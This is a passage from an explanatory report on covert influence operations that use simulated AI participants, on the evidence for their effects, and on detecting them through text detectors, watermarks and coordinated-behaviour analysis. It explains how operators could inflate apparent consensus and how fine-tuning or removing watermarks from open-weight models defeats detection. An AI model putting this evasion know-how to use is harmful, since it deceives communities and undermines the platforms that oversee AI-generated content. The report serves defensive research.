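Simulated participants can also mislead readers about how much support a proposal has without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose 20 residents comment on the plan to close the county clinic on Sundays, 8 in favour and 12 against. An operator then adds 10 simulated comments in favour. Apparent support rises from 40% to 60% (18 of 30 comments), although no resident has changed their mind.

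In general, if a thread has *n* real comments, *f* of them in favour, then adding *s* simulated ones raises apparent support to

(*f* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

To reach a target share *t*, the operator needs

*s* = (*tn* − *f*)/(1 − *t*)

In this thread, 4 simulated comments would produce a tie, 10 would produce 60% support and 40 would produce 80%. In a thread a hundred times as long, reaching 60% would take 1,000. False consensus is therefore easiest to create in small local discussions, where a few accounts can reverse the apparent majority and few outsiders are watching.

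The false impression can also grow without more simulated comments. If four of the twelve opponents conclude that they are outnumbered and delete their comments, apparent support rises to 18 out of 26, or 69%. Experiments can test whether people respond this way.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the answers matched the actors', but the effect was greatly weakened when one ally gave the right answer. An opponent of the clinic plan would still see twelve allies in the thread, so Asch's result applies better to one person surrounded by a persona network than to an argument with real people on both sides.

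Adults seem to resist pressure when they know it comes from a machine. Vollmer and colleagues, in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), repeated Asch's conformity test with a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine followed the robots' wrong answers, while adults followed wrong answers only from other people. This gives influence operators a reason to hide that a participant is a machine.

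Language models can exert group pressure in conversation. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. People felt more pressure from several agents and moved further towards the agents' position. The content of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the study is close to a direct test of false consensus. However, it took place in a laboratory and does not show how long the change lasted.

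A field experiment suggests that false approval can spread among real users. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave one artificial upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing website. The final ratings of those comments were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment measured votes on comments rather than political beliefs, but votes often determine which comments a reader sees.

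Experiments on social conventions suggest how many accounts it might take to change a group's behaviour. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put people in groups of 20 to 30 and paid pairs of members for agreeing on a name for a pictured face. After each group settled on a name, confederates began insisting on another. The new name took over when the confederates made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities failed.

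Ten simulated comments in a thread of thirty would exceed a quarter, but that threshold does not apply directly here. Players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money only by matching. A resident who needs the clinic on Sundays, however, loses something by giving in. The finding applies better where people mainly want to fit in, such as in choosing a hashtag or deciding how rude forum members may be.

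Researchers have measured conformity, herding and tipping points separately, but nobody appears to have measured whether a covert network of language models changes what people in a real community believe other members think.

### Damage to the discussion

An operation may do harm, most simply through harassment, even if it persuades no one and never creates a majority. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that harassment had silenced some dissidents. This is an operator's own account of success, but it is plausible because a person can withstand one insult more easily than hundreds.

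Machine-written posts may also crowd out real ones. In one day, Kilcher's bots wrote more than a tenth of the posts on 4chan's politics board. This shows that a few accounts can produce a large share of a board's posts, but not that other users wrote less. To measure crowding out, researchers would have to compare how much real people post, and how many replies they get, with and without the bots.

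The closest experiment tested AI that people used openly. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) placed 680 Americans in small online discussion groups and gave some of the groups AI tools to help them write. Some of the tools led people to write more, but they also made the discussions seem lower in quality and less authentic. Real people were posting in every group, so hidden AI participants might have a different effect.

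Salvi and colleagues' debate study gives a partial measure of distrust of real people. Participants knew that some opponents were AI, and those who had faced another person correctly identified their opponent as human only 52% of the time. Members of r/ChangeMyView now also know that some of their opponents were AI. After the Zurich disclosure, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

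Propagandists can also exploit people's suspicion that participants are fake. The 2017 campaign against Polish protesters, one of Nimmo's examples, accused real demonstrators of astroturfing. Such accusations become more believable as people learn of more simulated participants. An official who dislikes the comments about the clinic could dismiss the twelve real opponents as bots, and they would find it hard to prove otherwise. No study has yet measured how often this happens or how many people stop taking part as a result.

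### Effects outside the laboratory

The best-known field study concerns the Internet Research Agency, whose staff wrote their posts by hand. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) linked survey responses from about 1,500 Americans to the posts they could have seen on Twitter during the 2016 election campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts. Strong Republicans had the most exposure, and posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians far outnumbered the agency's. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

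This is strong evidence that the Twitter campaign did not swing large numbers of voters. The evidence is weaker for the most exposed people, because 1% of the sample of 1,500 is only 15 people. Many of them also supported Trump already, so their views could move little further in the direction the agency wanted. The study also did not cover Facebook, Instagram or the rallies the agency organised.

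*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. After the site adopted AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. But the experiment asked people to read the articles, so it could not show how many would have found the site on their own or changed their minds after doing so.

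Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who worked on that study, have since measured a different outcome. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they describe their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. They followed 11 stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Nobody had been mentioning Cartier jewellery in connection with Zelenskyy, for example, so they could count posts on X that used both names before and after the story appeared. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after its release.

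Linvill argues that changing the subject can sometimes be as powerful as changing minds, since policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. This is a form of false consensus with a much smaller audience. The 8% figure is a real effect, but it counts mentions, which can include those from people debunking the story and accounts the campaign paid. The campaign also reached the influencers' existing followers, which a network of new personas would not have had.

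### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

In a laboratory study, researchers already have people's attention, which an operator has to win. Hackenburg and colleagues kept people in conversation for a median of 14 minutes, and they doubt that this would be easy to do with unpaid people. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a message, and they also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai note. Posts differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre post that a million people see can matter more than an excellent one with 57 views.

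A rough formula shows how quickly a large effect shrinks. If a campaign reaches a share *r* of the public, moves each person it reaches by *e* points, and a share *d* of that movement lasts, the average lasting change is

*r* × *e* × *d*

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinions by 12.9 points, and about 15% of that change remained months later. If an operator held such a conversation with 1% of voters, average opinion would eventually move by 0.01 × 12.9 × 0.15, or about 0.02 points. No ordinary survey could detect that change, and it would not matter in most elections.

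If the same formula is applied to a small forum instead, simulated participants who talked to half of its regular members would move average opinion there by about 1 point after several months, and more if they kept returning. A national survey could miss this change because it would include few or none of those members. Field studies can also miss gradual change, because they usually compare people over weeks or months, while an agent could stay in a community for years. If a campaign changes what a whole community talks about, members who never saw its posts will be affected too, which makes them a poor comparison group.

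Rand points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to engage with it. Simulated participants may avoid this limit because they can join arguments that people are already having in a forum. The Zurich accounts had no trouble getting replies, but they posted in a forum built for such arguments.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta's October 2026 review of AI-assisted influence operations, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far. Investigators can document in great detail what operators produce, but a large output does not necessarily mean a large effect.

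In their *Science* article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that future swarms could create a false appearance of consensus, harass people on a large scale and weaken trust in institutions. The absence of an effect in 2016 does not refute this warning, because hired commenters could not keep up thousands of individual conversations, and much of the harm described would not show up as a change in anyone's vote. But the warning combines effects that researchers have measured only separately, and it depends on the swarms finding an audience, which most known campaigns have not done.

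Simulations cannot settle the disagreement over whether simulated participants change people's opinions. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated influence campaigns among as many as 100,000 agents and recorded how their beliefs changed. The people running the simulation set those beliefs and the rules for changing them, so the results can show how a campaign might unfold but not whether real people would respond.

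Platforms could get better evidence without deceiving anyone. After removing a network of fake accounts, a platform knows which threads those accounts joined. It could compare those threads with similar ones the network did not join, looking at what real users wrote afterwards and how many stopped posting. Operators choose their targets, so the two sets of threads would never match perfectly, but the comparison would at least cover the people whom a national survey leaves out.

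## Detecting machine-written posts from the text

A platform has to find a network of simulated participants before it can study what the network did. The posts are an obvious place to start because the platform already has them and software can check each one with little computing power. A detector can measure how predictable the words are, learn from labelled examples, or look for a statistical mark that the model's provider added.

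### How predictable the words are

Language models favour words to which they give a high probability, so text that a second model finds predictable is more likely to be machine-written. The usual measure is perplexity, this time averaged over words and not over whole replies. For a text of *L* words, *w*₁ to *w*ₗ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × [log *P*(*w*₁) + log *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log *P*(*w*ₗ | *w*₁ … *w*ₗ₋₁)])

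If a model gives the four words of a comment probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25, the comment's perplexity is 2.2. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.8 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to 7.1 because two of the words are unlikely. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing fails when the subject is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than typical human writing, because the detector scored it without the prompt and "capybara" rarely appears near "astrophysics".

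Two methods from before 2025 correct for this by comparing the text with what a model would have expected at each point. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, take each position in a text, keep the real words before it, and draw 10,000 alternatives from a language model. They then calculate the log probability of the real text, log *P*(*x*), and the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the log probabilities of the alternative versions. The score is

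*d* = (log *P*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

If the text being checked has a log probability of −60, and the alternatives average −75 with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 3. In tests, machine-written text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. On short stories, the method detected 87% of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging 1% of human stories.

A positive score means the writer chose likely words more often than random sampling from the scoring model's probabilities would. Training a model as an assistant tends to raise the score because it concentrates probability on a few conventional answers. Fine-tuning on real posts spreads the probability out again, which helps explain why Dawkins and colleagues found this kind of detector close to useless on tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

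Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues developed, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log perplexity under one model by a quantity called log cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *P*₁(*v* | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) × log *P*₂(*v* | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *v* runs over every word the models could write at position *i*. The capybara text had a log perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity was about 3.0. Any text about an astrophysicist capybara would contain unlikely words, but this one was more predictable than the models' own predictions implied. Binoculars flagged it as machine-written because its score was below the threshold of about 0.9.

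Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts (the false positive rate). It can wrongly flag famous texts that models have memorised. It flagged three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, which it scored at 0.76. In languages that its two models handled poorly, it seldom flagged human text but missed much of the machine-written text.

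### Learning from examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects human-written and machine-written texts and labels them. The developer then fine-tunes an existing language model to output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be machine-written, instead of predicting a word. The classifier can use any regular difference between the two sets, including differences that nobody thought to measure.

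A trained classifier's accuracy depends on the new text resembling its training examples. OpenAI's 2019 detector caught most of GPT-2's output, but two versions of it scored 0.57 and 0.56 on AUROC when Bao and colleagues tested them on GPT-4's writing. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers had learned patterns in GPT-2's writing that differed from those in GPT-4's. Pagan and colleagues avoided this problem by training each detector on output from the model it was meant to catch.

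A classifier can also learn to separate posts by something other than who wrote them. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) started with 3,000 real social media posts about nine disasters. For each post, a model made a copy with corrected spelling and grammar, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model wrote a new post from the same facts, and a model then made the new post more emotional. OSM-Det, a classifier trained on social media, flagged 39.0% of the machine-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

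Retraining the last step of OSM-Det on other disaster posts raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82, but much of what it learned was how the human and machine-written posts had been prepared. A much simpler program that used only seven superficial features of a post, such as its length and whether it contained a hashtag or a long dash, scored 0.78 at telling the original human posts from the factual machine-written ones. On the same comparison, a retrained OSM-Det scored 0.73, and only 0.59 after the researchers removed the hashtags, links, user mentions and dashes.

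### Marks added by the provider

A watermark is a pattern, too slight for a reader to notice, that a provider adds to a model's choice of words. In a well-known design, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then increases the probability of every green word. The lists change at each step, so no word is always green.

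Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The waits on Mondays are", and gives "long" a probability of 0.5, "awful" 0.3 and "endless" 0.2. Only "awful" is green. If the software doubles the weight of green words, the probability of "awful" rises from 0.3 to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The sentence reads naturally whichever word the model picks.

Anyone with the key can later work out which words were green, without running the model. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green at each step, a human writer will use about *γT* green words in a text of *T* words. With *G* green words, the test is

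*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*T* × *γ* × (1 − *γ*))

If half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word text contains 130 green words, *z* is 4.2. About one human text in 90,000 would score that high. A 20-word post with 13 green words has the same share of green words, but its *z* is only 1.3, which about one human post in eleven would reach.

A provider can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance, but detecting the watermark requires a reasonable amount of text. Watermarks are also weaker when somebody rewrites the text afterwards, or when the next word is nearly certain and the software has little to choose between. A provider can instead keep a record of what its model wrote and search for matches, much as OpenAI did with the Fish Food tweets.

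Hans and colleagues point out that both approaches require full control of the model. People who download an open-weight model also run the software that picks its words, so they can leave out the step that favours green words. A developer could try to train the pattern into the parameters, but users can train those parameters further. A watermark can help a platform recognise text from a provider that cooperates, but not text from an operator who runs an altered model, and a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the post.

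### Detectors in 2026

On long documents, the best current detectors are far more accurate than the older methods. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial detectors and the most capable general-purpose models on more than 36,000 essays, reviews, news articles, stories and other documents. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model given just each document and a request to judge who wrote it, both caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

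The table shows the share of documents that each system classified correctly in a smaller sample of 860. The last column covers documents for which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the words, so the correct answer was "AI".

| Detector | Human text | Fully machine-written text | Human ideas, machine wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
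| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | Not scored |

General-purpose models have quickly become good at detecting machine-written text. Judging the same documents by their wording, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55%, while GPT-5.2 averaged 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the comparison doesn't favor the company, since a general-purpose model matched its product at a lower price.

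Other tests show that Pangram rarely flags human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from an early control period, and it flagged two of them. A free detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages. Pangram did less well at finding machine-written text in languages other than English, where it caught 71%, though the free detector caught only 36%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts or on a sample from recent models. The result on human texts doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 right.

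Text from newer models can still be harder to detect. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), a range of language models used as detectors correctly classified text from Llama 3.3 70B 80% of the time on average, but text from Claude Opus 4.7 only 73% of the time. These averages include older detectors that did little better than guessing, so they understate the best detectors' accuracy.

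The detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labeled machine-written, and GPTZero labeled 108 of them human. At least one detector was wrong about each of those 108 articles, and nobody outside the newsroom can easily tell which.

A platform that used a general-purpose model to detect machine-written posts would also be able to identify accounts from their writing, which its users might not want. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone.

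### Why social media posts are harder

The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged 751 words, while a reply on X may have fifteen. With so few words, one unusual word choice can change a post's average score, and scores for human posts vary widely.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show that a fixed threshold flags more human texts as machine-written when the texts are shorter, because their scores vary more. They measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process; 200 tokens is about 150 words. If a threshold flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, it lies 1.64 standard deviations from the human average. At 10 tokens, the scores are √20, or about 4.5, times as spread out, so the same threshold lies only 0.37 standard deviations from the average and should flag about 36% of human texts. The detector Binoculars flagged 29%.

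The table gives results for Binoculars on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The last column uses a separate threshold for each text length, set so that Binoculars would wrongly flag about 5% of human texts.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, using the 200-token threshold | Machine-written texts caught, using a threshold for that length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
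| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

The right threshold keeps a detector from wrongly flagging many human writers, but it cannot make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. Janga and Zhan estimate that a detector using only average log probability would need texts of about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of the machine-written ones. They recommend that a detector return no verdict when a text is too short.

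Posts are also informal, with slang, abbreviations and missing punctuation. A threshold tuned on news and essays may not suit them, because error rates can vary with the kind of writing. On 50-token passages, a single threshold on average log probability wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages as machine-written, compared with 0.8% of news passages.

On Zhou and Zhan's disaster posts, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questions to language models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 on AUROC. At thresholds meant to hold the false positive rate to 5%, the best method caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts. The language models questioned were small open-weight models from 2024, so these results do not contradict the strong results for Gemini 4 Carbon. But the generator was also small, and inexpensive fine-tuning was enough to make its posts look ordinary. Neither study tested a leading 2026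 model as a detector on short posts from a fine-tuned generator, the case that matters most for influence operations.

Many honest posts are partly machine-written too, because people use models to correct their spelling, translate a comment or make a complaint more polite. Researchers disagree on when such a post counts as machine-written. One collection that Desai and colleagues used labels human text "AI" after a model has changed a median of 2% of the words, while Pangram applies that label only when the editing passes a threshold.

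Either definition can lead a platform to the wrong conclusion. A nurse in Ohio who has a model tidy her comment about a clinic is still a real resident giving her own opinion. In "cyborg" propaganda, a person may edit a model's draft so thoroughly that the wording becomes human, but the campaign is still deceptive.

### The limit on accuracy

The difference between human and machine writing limits how accurate any text detector can be. Let *H*(*A*) be the probability that a human-written text falls in a set *A* of texts, and *M*(*A*) the probability that a machine-written one does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between *M*(*A*) and *H*(*A*) over all sets *A*. It is 0 when people and machines write the same things equally often, and 1 when they never write the same thing.

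A detector in effect picks a set *A* and flags every text in it. If half the texts are human and half machine-written, its accuracy is

½ × *M*(*A*) + ½ × (1 − *H*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ × (*M*(*A*) − *H*(*A*)) ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The invented replies about the clinic show how fine-tuning lowers this limit. The assistant model wrote balanced explanations 70% of the time, against 10% for real users, and wrote every other type of reply less often than they did. TV was therefore 0.60, so a detector that saw only the type of reply could be right at most 80% of the time. After fine-tuning, balanced explanations were still the only type the model overused, but at 15%, so TV fell to 0.05 and the best possible accuracy to 52.5%. A real detector sees the words too, so its limit is higher, but that limit also falls as the model's writing gets closer to people's.

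Several posts from one account provide more evidence than a single post. In 100 replies, the fine-tuned model writes about 15 balanced explanations where real users write 10, and a detector that counts them can be right about 78% of the time. In 400 replies, the numbers are about 60 and 40, and accuracy rises to about 94%. Garland (2026) explains in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, citing earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues, that if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is *δ*, reliable detection takes a number of texts proportional to 1/*δ*². For a *δ* of 0.05, 1/*δ*² is 400.

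Adding up evidence across an account's posts assumes that the posts are independent and that one writer produced them all. Fifty replies in a single argument about a clinic will resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than fifty independent posts. An account that mixes human and machine-written posts also gives a weaker signal. If an operator uses many accounts that each post only rarely, a detector has little text to combine for each one, unless the platform can first connect the accounts by their behaviour.

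Garland adds that people do not all write alike. If one person's writing lies within *δ* of a model's, any detector that catches a share *β* of the model's texts must also flag at least *β* − *δ* of that person's. If a share *π* of the population writes like this, the average false positive rate is at least

*π* × (*β* − *δ*)

Garland gives an illustrative example in which 10% of people write so much like the machine that any detector's rate of flagging their texts is within 5 percentage points of its rate for machine-written texts. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written texts must therefore wrongly flag at least 75% of the texts by these people, or at least 7.5% of all human-written texts.

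The formula is sound, but the 10% overlap looks much too high for long texts by current assistants. If even 1% of the human documents in Desai and colleagues' test had been that close to machine writing, Pangram is sensitive enough that it would have flagged about 89 of them, but it flagged none. Garland supports the 10% figure partly by citing the mistakes of detectors from 2023, which may only show that those detectors were poor. A large overlap is much more plausible for a ten-word reply or for text from a model fine-tuned on the same forum.

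### How many flags are right

A low false positive rate can still produce many wrong accusations, because people write most posts. Suppose a platform checks one million posts and 2% of them are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of these, with a false positive rate of 1%, flags 18,000 of the 20,000 machine-written posts. It also wrongly flags 9,800 of the 980,000 human posts, so only about 65% of its flags are correct.

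If a share *b* of posts are machine-written, and the detector catches a share *t* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of human posts, the share of flags that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to the same million posts. Its last two rows use rates measured in tests. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars on the shortest texts, and Desai and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon on long ones.

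| Caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 30% | 1% | 6,000 | 9,800 | 38% |
| 10.5% (Binoculars, 10 tokens) | 5% | 2,100 | 49,000 | 4% |
| 97% (Gemini 4 Carbon, long documents) | 0.01% | 19,400 | 98 | 99.5% |

When an operator fine-tunes a model and the detector catches 30% of its posts instead of 90%, the number of people wrongly accused stays the same, but they make up most of those flagged. The last row is optimistic for a real platform, because most posts there are closer in length to those in the row above. A platform could make a larger share of its flags correct by checking only suspicious accounts. If half the posts it checked were machine-written, 97% of its flags would be correct even with the detector catching only 30% of machine-written posts.

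### Who gets accused

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors classified 61% of them as machine-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

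Detectors probably flag people writing in a second language more often because their text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict it. These writers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American pupils' essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The rise fits this explanation, but not all of it consists of false accusations, because ChatGPT had edited the essays. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

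Later studies dispute that detectors generally have this bias. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, both before and after grammar correction.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in both its original and professionally edited forms. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from extremely low to extremely high.

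| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (RoBERTa) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank, a simple predictability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A detector that flags every manuscript has, at the least, a badly chosen threshold. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show how much of each error rate is due to bias against non-native writers. Editing by a native speaker is a more informative test, and it made some detectors less likely to flag a manuscript and others more likely. This suggests that the detectors respond to style in different ways rather than sharing a bias against imperfect English. One of the researchers works for the editing company, which has an interest in how detectors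 treat edited text.

The newest products seem to avoid the worst of this problem on long texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in Desai and colleagues' test. If only 1% of those documents had come from non-native writers, the error rate in Liang and colleagues' study would have produced about 59 wrong flags. Pangram's result may not hold for short posts, which give even a well-calibrated Binoculars little text to analyze.

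How a platform uses a detector's labels also affects who is accused. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both seldom labelled them "AI". When the researchers also counted the "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. A moderator who wants to catch lightly edited propaganda would be tempted to do the same, and would wrongly flag more honest writers.

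Correctly flagging a post as machine-written can still harm a person who had a good reason to use a model. Dawkins and colleagues note that generative AI helps people write clearly in a language they do not speak well. Someone caught in a flood, for example, might use a model to translate a call for help. Zhou and Zhan warn that an emergency service could miss such a call if it discarded posts flagged as machine-written.

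## Detecting accounts and networks by their behaviour

Ten accounts can each post a believable comment about the county clinic and still look suspicious together, for instance if they keep sharing the same obscure links within a minute of one another. Ten strangers would rarely make the same choices so often. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), most detection of fake networks relies on the assumption that genuine users show some individuality, so a group without it may be coordinated.

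A detector that compares accounts can find hired commenters as well as language models, because it works whether or not a machine wrote their posts. It can also use evidence that a short post does not contain.

### From a trace to a cluster

Many later studies follow a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) tested on Twitter in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. An investigator guesses what coordinated accounts would do and chooses a trace, a record of behaviour that would reveal it. Software measures how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace, keeps only the strongest links and finds clusters of linked accounts. A person then reads what the accounts in each cluster posted.

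| Trace | Subject | What the clusters contained |
|---|---|---|
| Account names passed between accounts | Accounts that people had checked for bots | 23 accounts that took the same name within five days |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts, in one group supporting the protests and two opposing them |
| Order of hashtags over a day | 2018 US midterm elections | 404 accounts posting through a gun-control app, and many smaller groups |
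| Reposts | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | One group attacking the organisation and one supporting it |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Accounts talking up particular coins, and many advertisers and spammers |

Pacheco and colleagues were able to run a bot detector on the accounts in three of these studies. In two of them, the detector rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

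Some shared behaviour is better evidence than the rest. Thousands of unconnected people may share a newspaper's front page, but few will share an obscure blog. Software therefore gives each item a weight that falls as more accounts use it. One common version, for an item that *n* out of *N* accounts used, is

weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 gets a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by 10 gets 6.9. The software multiplies each weight by the number of times an account shared the link. It then compares two accounts by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, as Smallville's software did with memories.

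With posting times, the chance of a coincidence is easy to calculate. Suppose two accounts each post in 10 separate minutes of a day, which has 1,440 minutes. If they choose their minutes independently and at random, the expected number of minutes in which both post is

10 × 10 / 1,440 ≈ 0.07

Six shared minutes would be 86 times the expected number. By chance, that would happen to about one pair of accounts in 280 billion.

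Investigators compare so many pairs, however, that they need a strict threshold. About one pair in 530 would share at least two minutes by chance. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 950 would share at least two minutes even if nobody was coordinating. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and one or two of them would probably share six minutes. Investigators can guard against such coincidences by looking for repetition. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that many people may share the same link, but the same people are unlikely to keep doing so within seconds of each other.

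### When independent people act alike

Real people's posts cluster in time because people sleep at night and post when something happens. If the county announces at noon that the clinic will close, two residents who have never met might each write six of their ten posts in the next half hour. On average, such a pair would share 6 × 6 / 30, or 1.2, minutes in that half hour alone. About one such pair in 13 would share three minutes or more, compared with one in 36,000 under the earlier assumption that people post at random minutes.

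A major event can sharply increase posting on a large platform. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. On 13 June 2025, the first day of a war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer. Channels also forward one another's messages quickly in ordinary times. About one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original, so a rule that treated every fast repost as suspicious would flag many people who follow the same source.

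A better baseline takes account of how active each account is and how popular each item is. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, build one by shuffling the data. Imagine a long table with one row for each time an account used a hashtag. Shuffling the hashtag column leaves every account with the same number of uses and every hashtag with the same popularity, but breaks any connection between particular accounts and particular hashtags. The researchers use a faster approximation of this shuffle to draw 100,000 chance similarities for each combination of activity levels. If *β* of these are at least as large as the similarity of the real pair, the pair's *p*-value is

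*p* = (1 + *β*) / (1 + 100,000)

A small *p* means that independent accounts with the same activity would rarely be so alike.

Raw similarity can mislead. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold would have flagged both pairs or neither. But *p* was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, because accounts that use hashtags hundreds of times will overlap heavily by chance.

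Silva and colleagues calculate separate *p*-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiply them. Two moderately unusual similarities, with *p*-values of 0.05 and 0.04, give 0.002. The product works as a score for ranking accounts but is not a true probability, because people who share the same links tend to use the same hashtags. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) instead favours keeping each kind of trace in a separate layer, because merging the layers can hide some groups.

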